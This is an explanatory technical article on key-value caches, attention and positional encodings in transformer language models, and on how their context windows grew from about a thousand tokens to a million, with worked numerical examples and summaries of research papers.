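# Key-value caches and longer context in transformer language models: how outputs stay coherent over longer passages

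## How a transformer uses the text before it

A transformer language model is a neural network that continues a text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once, including its own output. The key-value cache (KV cache) stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, so the model does not have to reprocess the whole text for every token it adds. Context windows have grown from a few paragraphs' worth of text to a million tokens, and the cache is much of the reason it is practical to fill them. Coherence over such lengths depends instead on an operation called attention, and on training.

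*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The original transformer had an encoder, which processed the sentence to translate, and a decoder, which generated the translation. Most later language models have kept only the decoder.

A decoder turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the 2017 model), with information about the token's position mixed in. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, six in the 2017 decoder and 34 in Gemma 3-4B, a small open model from Google. All layers have the same structure but different weights, which are numbers learned in training. In each layer, an attention step brings information from other tokens into each token's vector, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. Both steps add their result to the vector they received, so each token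 has one running vector from the bottom of the stack to the top, which researchers call the residual stream.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each output token thus becomes part of the input, so the next prediction can depend on it.

A model can likewise refer to earlier parts of a conversation because their text is supplied again with each new message. According to Anthropic's *prompt caching* guide for its programming tool Claude Code, the model retains nothing between requests, so the tool resends the standing instructions and all earlier messages and results each time.

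### Attention

For each token in each layer, the model multiplies the token's vector by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the keys of the tokens it may draw on. The better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value goes into the result. Vaswani and colleagues write the operation for all tokens at once:

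$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. For a single token at position $t$ in a language model, this comes to

$$o_t=\sum_{j=1}^{t}a_{tj}\,v_j,\qquad a_{tj}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

The right-hand formula is the softmax, which turns a row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, and dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ brings the variance back to 1. Without this scaling, the largest score would take nearly all the weight when the vectors are long, leaving almost no gradient for training.

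Both sums stop at $t$ because of the causal mask, which lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The software applies the mask by setting the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which the exponential turns into weights of zero.

This example uses the text "The cat sat" and invented numbers small enough to work by hand. Each key has 4 entries, so $\sqrt{d_k}=2$, and each value has 2 entries.

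| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (10, 0) |
| cat | (0, 2, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 10) |
| sat | (2, 0, 2, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (10, 10) |

The query of "sat" has dot products 0, 4 and 2 with the three keys. Halving gives scores of 0, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The output is

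$$0.09\,(10,0)+0.67\,(0,10)+0.24\,(10,10)\approx(3.3,\ 9.1)$$

Two thirds of the weight goes to "cat", the subject of the verb. For "cat", the scores for "The" and "cat" are 1 and 0, which give weights of 0.73 and 0.27 and an output of (7.3, 2.7). No word comes before "The", so its output is its own value, (10, 0).

In practice, a layer runs many such operations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices. The 2017 model had eight heads per layer, with keys of length 64. When Vaswani and colleagues inspected the attention weights of their trained models, they saw that different heads had learned different tasks, many apparently related to grammar and meaning.

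Attention can reach a token at any distance in one step, which matters for long texts. In a recurrent network, the design that the transformer displaced, information from a token $n$ places back has to survive $n$ successive updates. Vaswani and colleagues argued that shorter paths make long-range dependencies easier to learn. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. They did not consider this a great burden at the time, because the sentences in their translation work usually had fewer tokens than the vectors had dimensions.

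### Why keys and values can stay in storage

The output for "cat" is (7.3, 2.7) both before and after "sat" is added, because the mask gives "sat" no weight in that output. Without the mask, "cat" would also attend to "sat", with a score of 0. The weights would become 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, and the output would become (7.9, 4.2). The next layer computes its key and value for "cat" from a vector that includes this output, so those would change too. The model would then have to recompute the whole text for every new token.

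The mask prevents this at every depth. In the lowest layer, a token's key and value depend only on that token and its position. The layer's output at that token depends only on it and the tokens before it, so the same is true of its key and value one layer up, and so on to the top of the stack. Appending a token at the end therefore changes no earlier key or value in any layer. Hugging Face's *Caching*, a documentation page for a widely used software library, gives the resulting procedure. At step $t$ the model computes a query, key and value for the newest token alone, appends the key and value to those in storage, and evaluates

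$$\mathrm{Attention}\big(q_t,\ [k_1,\dots,k_{t-1},k_t],\ [v_1,\dots,v_{t-1},v_t]\big)$$

The model computes keys and values separately in each layer, so each layer has its own cache. It doesn't need to store queries from earlier tokens, because each query is used only to update its own token, and that update is already done.

### Prefill and decode

Generation with a cache has two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the model can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel because they are available from the start. This produces the keys and values for the whole prompt, along with the first token of the reply. In decode, the model generates the rest of the reply one token at a time. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats prefill as building a representation of the context and decode as the actual text generation.

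The saving is easy to count. Call one token's trip through all the layers a token-pass, and take a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a reply of 1,000. Without a cache, the model must process the prompt plus the $k-1$ reply tokens so far in order to write reply token $k$. Over the whole reply that makes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{1000}(1000+k-1)=1{,}000{,}000+499{,}500=1{,}499{,}500$$

token-passes. With a cache, prefill takes 1,000 and yields the first reply token, and each of the other 999 takes one more, for a total of 1,999. The number of query-key comparisons falls too.

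| | Without a cache | With a cache |
|---|---|---|
| Token-passes | 1,499,500 | 1,999 |
| Query-key comparisons, per head and layer | 1,166,666,500 | 1,999,000 |

In the top row, the cache reduces the work by a factor of 750. The speed-up is smaller because hardware that processes many tokens in parallel shortens the time the repeated work would take without a cache. The gap between running with and without the cache widens as the text grows.

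Even with a cache, the model must compare each new query with every stored key, because the attention weights depend on how well they match and the query can't be computed until the new token exists. In the example, the weight on "The" was 0.73 for "cat" and 0.09 for "sat", so the key of "The" alone doesn't determine its weight for a later token. The model also can't replace the old entries with a single running average, because each query requires a different average. The attention work for a new token therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text before it. Without a cache, Hugging Face notes, it grows with the square of that length.

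Decode is limited more by memory than by arithmetic. The survey *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) describes it as small computations at each step that repeatedly stream the cache from memory. Prefill therefore benefits most from computing power, while decode benefits most from memory bandwidth. For decode, bandwidth can matter as much as having room for the cache, which grows with every token.

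Prices give a rough idea of how much work a stored cache saves. A provider can keep the cache of a prompt and use it again when a later request opens with the same text, which is called prefix reuse. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* page lists three prices per million input tokens for its model Claude Fable 5.2: $8 at the normal rate, $10 when the system also saves the cache for five minutes, and $0.20 when it reads the tokens from a saved cache. At these rates, processing 100,000 tokens of conversation history for each new message costs 80 cents from scratch and 2 cents from a saved cache, not counting the new message and the reply. Prices don't show the provider's actual costs, but marketing alone is unlikely to explain a 40-fold difference.

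### The same output, apart from rounding

Storing a vector and reading it back does not alter it, so in exact arithmetic a model with a cache writes precisely what it would write without one. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, put this to the test. Their starting point is that keys and values are fixed functions of the residual stream. If $\bar h_p$ is the vector entering a layer at position $p$, after rescaling to a standard size, then

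$$v_p=\bar h_p W_v,\qquad k_p=\mathrm{rotate}_p(\bar h_p W_k)$$

where $W_v$ and $W_k$ are that layer's learned matrices and the rotation encodes the position. They recorded residual vectors, keys and values in six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters (SmolLM2-135M, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen3-0.6B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 3-4B) and rebuilt the keys and values from the residual vectors. In every layer with full attention the rebuilt numbers matched the cached ones to the last bit.

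The exception was Gemma, where 29 of the 34 layers attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens. Its values matched, but its keys did not, because those layers count positions from the start of the window and the reconstruction counted from the start of the text. Ignoring the windows during recomputation cut Gemma's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending for a passage, from 49.2% to 25.0%, about the score expected from random guessing.

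Qasim and colleagues also had each model generate 30 tokens twice, once with the cache and once by reprocessing the full text at every step. All six models, including Gemma, produced the same tokens both ways, but took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long without the cache, even on such a short text.

These results are not very surprising, since the identity follows from the definition of the architecture and the experiment mainly confirms that the software implements it correctly. The paper's practical proposal seems less sound. It would save memory by keeping a single residual vector per token and rebuilding every layer's keys and values from it, but each layer needs its own residual vector. Computing layer 20's vector from layer 1's requires running the layers in between again, and the paper's timings of the rebuilding step do not appear to include that.

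Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 1000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1000, because 1004 rounds down each time. Adding the two fours first gives 1010, because 1008 rounds up. Cached and uncached runs group their additions differently. The resulting errors are tiny, but they can change which token the model outputs when two candidates are nearly tied.

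Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, measured how often runs with and without a key-value cache diverge in LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B on school mathematics problems. In 16-bit arithmetic, all 31,500 pairs of cached and uncached runs diverged within 128 tokens, even when the model always took the most probable token. In a separate test on 600 problems per model, about 1% of tokens changed in 16-bit arithmetic and none changed in 32-bit.

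The precision test is more reliable than the main runs. The KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, averaged above 10 in the main runs and about 0.11 in the precision test. Part of that gap is expected, because two runs continue different texts once they diverge. But at least half of the runs diverged at the first step, which does not fit a flip rate of 1%, so something besides rounding probably differed between the two set-ups. Accuracy was also higher with the cache in eight of nine conditions, but the accuracies were all between 1% and 7%, perhaps partly because the 128-token limit cut answers short, so they are weak evidence of whether a cache helps or harms.

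These results are consistent with the identical outputs that Qasim and colleagues found. If each token has a 1% chance of changing, there is about a one-in-six chance that all six runs of 30 tokens will show no difference.

The effect on the text is usually mild at first. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports sending a large Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, again always taking the most probable token. The order of additions varied with the number of requests the server was handling, and the model produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company kept the order of additions constant, including how the cached entries enter the sum, all 1,000 replies were the same.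 Long chains of reasoning are affected more. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that small rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different reasoning and change the accuracy of the answers.

An exact cache leaves the output unchanged apart from rounding. A model that loses track of a story with its cache on would also lose track with it off, while running more slowly and using more computation. The cache makes long contexts practical, but the coherence comes from attention to the earlier text and from the training that shaped the matrices used to compute each query, key and value. The stored vectors may well encode things the text never states, perhaps including plans for later sentences, but the text and the weights determine them completely. Methods that compress or discard cached entries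 can change the output because they change what the model attends to.

### Coherent span

A model's coherent span is the length of text, conversation or task over which its output stays consistent with what came before and with its goal. This length depends on the kind of consistency. Grammatical consistency, such as making a verb agree with its subject or closing a bracket, mostly requires only the last few dozen tokens. Factual consistency requires more. A character who loses an arm in the second chapter should still be missing it in the ninth, and a program has to keep using the function names it defined at the start. Keeping to a goal is harder still, since every step of a long proof can be valid even as the proof moves away from the theorem. An assistant instructed to be formal and cautious should also remain so after two hundred exchanges. A model can maintain one kind of consistency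 and fail at another, and models often write faultless sentences in a plot that contradicts itself.

The context window limits how much text attention can reach, but the span over which the output stays coherent can be far shorter, partly because of how the softmax divides attention. Suppose one earlier token holds the relevant fact and $n$ others all score equally. To get half of the attention weight, the relevant token must outscore the others by $\ln n$, which is 6.9 for a thousand others and 13.8 for a million. Whether the model's queries and keys can produce a gap that large depends on training.

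A longer span also takes more computation at inference, partly because the model attends to more past tokens. With 100,000 tokens of context, each full-attention head makes 100,000 comparisons to produce the next token, compared with 1,000 for a 1,000-token context. The number of layers stays the same, so the model has more text to draw on but no more successive steps to process it.

A model can also do more sequential processing by writing more tokens before it answers. Each token it writes adds a pass through all its layers, and because the token comes back as input, later passes can build on the results of earlier ones. A 34-layer model that answers at once has 34 layers of processing between the end of the question and the first word of the answer. If it first writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, there can be about 34,000. These tokens also add keys and values to the cache, so every later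 token has to attend to them too.

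## From 2017: longer context windows

### Before transformers

The n-gram models that preceded neural networks predicted each word from only the last few words, typically two to four. They could not keep to a topic. In a letter about elephants, "elephant" was as improbable on the second page as on the first. The cache language model, a refinement from 1990, raised the probability of words that had occurred recently. In its simplest form it mixes two estimates:

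$$P(w)=(1-\lambda)\,P_{\text{n-gram}}(w)+\lambda\,P_{\text{recent}}(w)$$

If the n-gram model gives "elephant" a probability of 1 in 100,000, but the word makes up 5 of the last 500, the mixture with $\lambda=0.1$ raises its probability to about 1 in 1,000. IBM's speech-recognition group found that a cache of this kind cut word errors by 24% once a speaker had dictated a few hundred words. This kind of cache has little in common with a KV cache apart from the name. It stores word counts but not word order, so it can't preserve who did what to whom.

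Recurrent networks keep some of the word order. They read a text one word at a time and update a single vector, $h_t=f(h_{t-1},x_t)$, from the previous vector and the new word. The vector stays the same size however long the text is, so new material gradually crowds out old details. Training is also difficult because the error signal tends to vanish or explode as it travels back through every update. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) reduced this problem but did not remove it. *Transformer-XL* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier finding that LSTM language models use about 200 words of context on average.

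### Fixed windows

A transformer keeps separate vectors for every token, but early transformers could do so only over short stretches of text. Developers cut the training text into fixed-length segments and trained the model on each segment separately. One character-level model from 2018 used segments of a few hundred characters. Earlier text could not influence the predictions in a segment, so the first few tokens of each segment had almost no context.

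Generating or scoring a text longer than the window was also slow. The window moved forward one token at a time, and each move dropped the oldest token and gave every remaining token a new position number. The stored keys and values no longer applied, so the model had to process the whole window again.

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a window of 1,024 tokens, or about 750 English words, so its samples could stay consistent in detail for only a page or two. A story could keep its main character for longer, because the name kept recurring in recent text, but a detail that appeared only in the first paragraph had left the window by the third page.

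### Transformer-XL

Dai and colleagues extended the context by saving the vectors that entered each layer during the previous segment. In the next segment, queries come only from the new tokens, while keys and values come from both segments. For layer $n$ and segment $\tau+1$, the model computes keys and values from

$$\tilde h^{\,n-1}_{\tau+1}=\big[\mathrm{SG}(h^{\,n-1}_{\tau})\circ h^{\,n-1}_{\tau+1}\big]$$

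where $\circ$ joins the two sequences end to end. SG, for "stop gradient", means that training treats the saved vectors as constants and does not trace errors back through them. The method resembles a KV cache, but it operates during training too, so the model learns to use text from outside the current segment.

The model can use information from more than one segment back because the saved vectors already contain information from the segment before them. Information can therefore move forward one segment with each layer. With 12 layers and segments of 100 tokens, the theoretical reach is about 1,200 tokens.

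The 2017 transformer's position numbers do not work with this scheme. If each segment counts its tokens from 1, the fifth token of the old segment and the fifth token of the new one carry the same position vector, and the model can't tell which came first. Dai and colleagues therefore encoded the distance between two tokens instead of the place of each. Their attention score between a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ is

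$$A_{ij}=q_i^{\top}k_j+q_i^{\top}W_R R_{i-j}+u^{\top}k_j+v^{\top}W_R R_{i-j}$$

Here $R_{i-j}$ is a fixed vector for the distance, and $W_R$, $u$ and $v$ are learned. The first term compares content, as in ordinary attention. The second gives certain distances a higher score, depending on the query. The third gives some tokens a higher score for every query, and the fourth does the same for certain distances.

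Dai and colleagues measured usable context as the longest context at which additional words still improved the hardest tenth of predictions by more than a set threshold. A Transformer-XL with 151 million parameters reached 900 words, compared with 500 for the best recurrent network of that size. In a separate comparison of models with 128 million parameters, Transformer-XL reached 700 words, the same model without saved states reached 300, and an ordinary transformer reached 128.

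Part of the benefit came from removing the poor predictions at the start of each segment, not from longer context. On a dataset of shuffled sentences, where earlier sentences are no help, saving states still lowered perplexity from 27.1 to 25.2. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a perplexity of 20 corresponds to an even choice among 20 tokens. Dai and colleagues also wrote that the model generated relatively coherent articles of thousands of tokens, with minor flaws. This was their own impression, and they did not measure coherence.

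### Beyond the training length

A transformer's weights don't limit the length of its input, since the same matrices apply to every token. The main obstacle to longer input is representing each token's position. In *Train Short, Test Long* (2021), Press, Smith and Lewis trained models on Wikipedia segments of 512 or 1,024 tokens and tested them on longer ones. The table shows roughly how many extra tokens the models could take before their predictions stopped improving.

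| Position method | Trained on 512 tokens | Trained on 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal, as in the 2017 transformer | 20 | 50 |
| Rotary | 200 | 100 |
| T5 bias, a learned number for each range of distances | 600 | 800 |

A model that learns a separate vector for each position can't go past the last position it was trained on. GPT-2, for example, has no vector for position 1,025. The T5 bias did best of these, but in this experiment it made training at least twice as slow.

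Leaving out explicit positions does not solve the problem, because models trained without them still form internal signals of position. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) reports that unfamiliar signals past the context window tend to make the attention distribution collapse.

### Rotary positions

Rotary position embedding (RoPE), introduced in 2021, is the rotation in the keys of the six models that Qasim and colleagues tested. It treats the entries of each query and key as pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. At position $m$, pair number $j$ becomes

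$$\begin{pmatrix}x'\\y'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos m\theta_j&-\sin m\theta_j\\ \sin m\theta_j&\cos m\theta_j\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\end{pmatrix},\qquad \theta_j=10000^{-2j/d}$$

where $d$ is the length of a key and $j$ runs from 0 to $d/2-1$. The dot product of two rotated vectors depends on the difference between their angles, so the score depends on the distance between the tokens and not on where they are in the text.

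In a small example, one pair turns 30° per token, and the query and key both equal (1, 0) before rotation. A query at position 5 turns 150° and becomes (−0.87, 0.5). A key at position 3 turns 90° and becomes (0, 1). Their dot product is 0.5, the cosine of 60°. At positions 105 and 103, the vectors are (0, −1) and (−0.87, −0.5), and the dot product is again 0.5. For adjacent tokens, it would be 0.87.

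Each key keeps the rotation for its own position, so the method works with a KV cache.

Although the distances are relative, a rotary model fails on longer text because its slow pairs go through only part of a turn within the training length. In LLaMA 7B, which Meta released in 2023, each key has 128 entries, or 64 pairs. The fastest pair completes a full turn every 6.3 tokens. The slowest needs about 54,000, so it turns less than 14° within LLaMA's training length of 2,048 tokens. The formula implies that 23 of the 64 pairs never complete a turn in training. At position 4,096, these pairs produce angles between query and key that did not occur in training.

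Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, showed how severe the effect could be. A rotary score is a sum of waves that vary with distance, and such a sum can stay small over one range and grow very large outside it. When the researchers fitted rotary score curves to random points between distances of 0 and 2,048, the curves stayed roughly between −1 and 1 inside that range but could exceed 8,000 beyond it. These curves did not come from a trained model, but LLaMA 7B also failed badly in practice, with its perplexity on books rising from 7.20 at 2,048 tokens to above 1,000 at 4,096. A model in this state can't answer a question at position 3,000 even when the evidence is only 100 tokens earlier.

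### Linear biases

Press and colleagues proposed Attention with Linear Biases (ALiBi), which has no position vectors or rotations. It subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to distance:

$$\text{score}_{ij}=q_i\cdot k_j-m\,(i-j)$$

The slope $m$ is fixed in advance and differs between heads. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. At a distance of 100 tokens, the steepest head subtracts 50, which reduces the weight to almost nothing. The shallowest subtracts 0.39 and keeps about two thirds of the weight. At 1,000 tokens, even the shallowest head keeps only 2%.

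A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with ALiBi on 1,024-token inputs matched the perplexity of a sinusoidal model trained on 2,048-token inputs when both were tested at the longer length. The ALiBi model trained 11% faster and used 11% less memory. In experiments by Press and colleagues, ALiBi's performance peaked at about twice the training length and remained strong up to 10,000 tokens.

However, a steady perplexity does not show that a model uses the whole text. Chi (2022), in *Receptive Field Alignment Enables Transformer Length Extrapolation*, found that ALiBi does not use tokens further away than the training length. Its penalty on distant tokens acts as a soft window, so the model can keep writing fluent, grammatical text past its training length but cannot use a fact from the first chapter of a long book.

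### Position interpolation

Chen and colleagues extended the context window of models that already used rotary positions by compressing the position numbers to fit the range used in training. To extend a window from $L$ to $L'$ tokens, they replaced position $m$ with $mL/L'$. Going from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens divides every position by 16, so neighbouring tokens are 1/16 of a position apart and the last token is still within that range. Rotation works for fractional positions as well as whole ones.

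The models needed only 1,000 further training steps to adapt. On books, the extended LLaMA 7B had a perplexity of 7.23 with 2,048 tokens of context and 6.77 with 32,768, so the additional text improved its predictions. Ordinary training on longer text, with the positions unchanged, extended the usable window only from 2,048 tokens to 2,560 after more than 10,000 steps.

Compression makes the order of nearby words harder to detect. The fastest pair normally turns 57° between one token and the next, but only 3.6° when positions are divided by 16. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) report in *YaRN* that earlier models extended by interpolation began to degrade beyond about eight times their original window, even with further training.

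### YaRN

YaRN treats fast and slow pairs differently. Fast pairs have already passed through every angle many times in training, and they encode the order of nearby tokens, so YaRN leaves them alone. Slow pairs would reach unfamiliar angles, so YaRN compresses them fully. If a pair makes $r$ turns within the original window and the new window is $s$ times longer, its new frequency is

$$\theta'=(1-\gamma)\,\frac{\theta}{s}+\gamma\,\theta$$

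For Llama models, $\gamma$ is 0 when $r$ is below 1, rises linearly as $r$ goes from 1 to 32, and is 1 when $r$ is above 32. Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, has a window of 4,096 tokens and 64 pairs per head, so YaRN leaves 21 pairs unchanged, fully compresses 18 and partly compresses the other 25.

YaRN also multiplies all attention scores by $(0.1\ln s+1)^2$, a formula that Peng and colleagues found by experiment. For a window 32 times longer, the factor is 1.81. Multiplying the scores widens the gaps between them and concentrates the weight on fewer tokens, which probably offsets some of the weight lost to the many additional tokens.

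Peng and colleagues trained Llama 2 on book segments of 64,000 tokens, for 400 steps with $s=16$ and then another 200 with $s=32$. The version with $s=32$ reached 128,000 tokens, twice the length it had trained on. Perplexity for the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 2.45 at 65,536 tokens to 2.37 at 131,072, although this test used only ten documents. The version with $s=16$ failed at the longer length. Training took 384 GPU-hours, compared with 6,400 for Code Llama, a programming model that Meta extended to about 100,000 tokens by raising the constant in the rotary formula from 10,000 to a million.

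Extending the context window lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 55.8% to 51.9%, but left its HellaSwag score about the same.

Some systems change $s$ as the text grows, so that short texts keep their original positions. This complicates caching, because every change of $s$ alters the rotation of every earlier key. Peng and colleagues advise storing the keys before rotation and rotating them at each step.

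### Why models still need long documents

Compressing positions keeps a model from failing on longer text, but the model still has to learn to use distant text. With interpolation to 8,192 tokens and no further training, LLaMA 7B had a perplexity below 20, compared with above 1,000 without interpolation and 7.20 in its original context window. After 200 steps of training, its perplexity was lower than the original 7.20.

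Training on short segments never rewards a model for finding something 20,000 tokens back. A longer text also divides attention among more tokens, so the relevant ones must outscore the rest by a wider margin, and the model has to learn to produce that margin in training.

Extending a model's context window can take little training, at least for predicting the next token. Chen and colleagues needed tens to hundreds of thousands of examples and found that the choice of examples made little difference. They suggest that the model is adapting to the new window rather than acquiring new knowledge. Suitably long text is scarcer than ordinary text. The Wikipedia articles that Dai and colleagues used averaged 3,600 tokens, so the YaRN experiments relied on books. Low perplexity is also weak evidence that a model can find and combine facts across a long input.

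### FlashAttention

Long training texts also have to fit in memory. In training and prefill, each attention head compares every query with every key, and for a text of $N$ tokens, standard software wrote all the scores to memory as a table with $N$ rows and $N$ columns. At two bytes per score, each head in each layer needs a table of about 2 megabytes for 1,024 tokens, 20 gigabytes for 100,000 and 2 terabytes for a million. An Nvidia A100, a common processor for this work at the time, has 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory. Decoding with a cache avoids the problem because each new token adds only one row of scores.

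Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, removed the need to store the table. Their software loads small blocks of queries, keys and values into fast memory on the chip, computes the scores for those blocks, adds the result to a running total and discards the scores. The difficulty is that the softmax divides by a sum over all the keys, which isn't known until the last block. The solution is to keep three things for each query: the highest score so far $\mu$, the sum of exponentials $\ell$, and the weighted sum of values $u$. When a new block arrives, the software finds the new highest score $\mu'$ and updates the others:

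$$\ell'=e^{\mu-\mu'}\ell+\sum_{j}e^{s_j-\mu'},\qquad u'=e^{\mu-\mu'}u+\sum_{j}e^{s_j-\mu'}v_j$$

The sums run over the keys in the new block, and the final output is $u/\ell$. (The original algorithm keeps $u/\ell$ up to date throughout, which is mathematically equivalent.)

In the earlier example, "sat" had scores of 0, 2 and 1 for "The", "cat" and "sat". Put "The" in the first block and the other two words in the second. After the first block, $\mu=0$, $\ell=1$ and $u=(10,0)$. The second block raises the highest score to 2, so the software multiplies the old totals by $e^{-2}=0.135$ before adding the new terms:

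$$\ell=0.135+1+0.368=1.503$$

$$u=0.135\,(10,0)+1\,(0,10)+0.368\,(10,10)\approx(5.03,\ 13.68)$$

Dividing gives (3.3, 9.1), the same output as before.

The additional memory grows in proportion to the length of the text, not its square. The method is also faster, because moving data takes more time than arithmetic. In a test with a medium-sized GPT-2, Dao and colleagues reduced traffic to the main memory from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the time for attention from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. The arithmetic increased by 13%, because the software recomputes scores during training instead of storing them.

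FlashAttention computes exact attention, apart from rounding, so it does not change what the model attends to. The number of comparisons still grows with the square of the sequence length, as noted in the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026). Both the interpolation and YaRN experiments used FlashAttention for training.

### From 2,000 tokens to a million

The leading open models still had context windows of about 2,000 tokens at the start of 2023. Extensions like those described above quickly lengthened them, and in 2024 Google reported retrieval tests of its Gemini 1.5 model with up to 10 million tokens.

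| Model | Year | Context window, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1,024 |
| LLaMA | 2023 | 2,048 |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 4,096 |
| Code Llama | 2023 | about 100,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | 1,000,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 1,000,000 |

Million-token context windows became an ordinary product feature in 2026. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announced the same price per token at every length. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists a million-token window for the model the company released on June 9. The Chinese company DeepSeek offers the same length in models whose weights anyone can download. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the two models it describes support a million tokens directly after pre-training, partly because a redesigned attention mechanism needs fewer computing resources at such lengths.

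Output limits are much lower. Claude Fable 5 can write up to 128,000 tokens per request, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the same limit for the model that followed in September. The website AI Toolbox (2026) lists a million-token window and a 128,000-token output limit for all of Anthropic's current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9. Because the window includes the output, a reply of the maximum length leaves at most 872,000 tokens for input. AI Toolbox estimates that a million tokens hold about 555,000 words with Anthropic's newer way of dividing text into tokens. At that rate, the longest reply is about 71,000 words, the length of a short novel.

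## From 2019: a smaller cache for each token

A model can work with a million tokens only if the server has room for their keys and values. With ordinary attention, the cache takes

$$\text{bytes per token}=2\times L\times H\times d_k\times w$$

The factor of 2 is for the key and the value. $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of key-value heads (heads with keys and values of their own), $d_k$ the length of each key or value, and $w$ the number of bytes per stored number.

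The largest LLaMA model has 65 billion parameters. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, list 80 layers, 64 heads and token vectors with 8,192 entries, which makes 128 entries per head. At 2 bytes per number, the cache takes

$$2\times80\times64\times128\times2=2{,}621{,}440$$

bytes per token, or about 2.6 terabytes for a million tokens. The weights take about 130 gigabytes at the same precision, so the cache would outgrow them after 50,000 tokens. three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026) has the same figure per token but a total of 2.5 terabytes, because it counts both tokens and bytes in powers of two.

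Multi-query and grouped-query attention reduce $H$. Latent attention replaces the separate keys and values with one shorter vector, and quantization reduces $w$. Some recent models, such as DeepSeek-V4, also store fewer entries than there are tokens.

### Why decoding speed depends on the cache

For each new token, the processor has to read every stored key and value from memory. In ordinary attention it then does only one multiplication and one addition with each number. Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, compared the two costs. If a server extends $b$ texts at once to a length of $n$ tokens, and the model's token vectors have $D$ entries, the ratio of memory traffic to arithmetic is roughly

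$$\frac{n}{D}+\frac{1}{b}$$

The term $1/b$ comes from reading the weights, which all the texts share, so processing more texts at once makes it small. The term $n/D$ comes from reading the cache. Each text has its own cache, so processing more texts doesn't reduce this term. When $n$ is close to $D$, the ratio is about 1. Processors can do arithmetic a hundred times faster than they can fetch numbers, so at that ratio they spend most of their time waiting for data.

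Recent measurements fit this analysis. Qiang, Gu and colleagues (*MosaicKV*, 2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on an Nvidia A800 processor with 256,000 tokens of context. Decoding used 90.5% of the memory bandwidth but only 10% of the capacity of the general-purpose arithmetic units. Attention took 85% of the time per token at 128,000 tokens and 98% at a million. A smaller cache therefore speeds up decoding at long contexts as well as saving memory.

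### Sharing keys and values between heads

Shazeer proposed multi-query attention, in which each head keeps its own queries but all heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. The heads can still weight the earlier tokens differently, because their queries differ, but they all average the same values. The cache shrinks by a factor equal to the number of heads. A model shaped like LLaMA 65B would need 40,960 bytes of cache per token instead of 2.6 million.

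In a small translation model with eight heads, sharing the keys and values cut the decoder's time per token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 26.7 to 26.5. In a language model of similar size, perplexity rose from 29.9 to 30.2. Shazeer also reached the same cache size by using fewer heads or shorter vectors, with models ranging from one ordinary head with 128 numbers to eight heads with 16 numbers each. Their perplexities were 30.9 to 31.2, so sharing did much less damage. Sharing also keeps the eight separate queries, which take no room in the cache.

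Larger models had more trouble with multi-query attention. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, trained several multi-query versions of T5, Google's encoder-decoder model. The training loss spiked often, and the finished models diverged as soon as the researchers fine-tuned them on tasks with long inputs.

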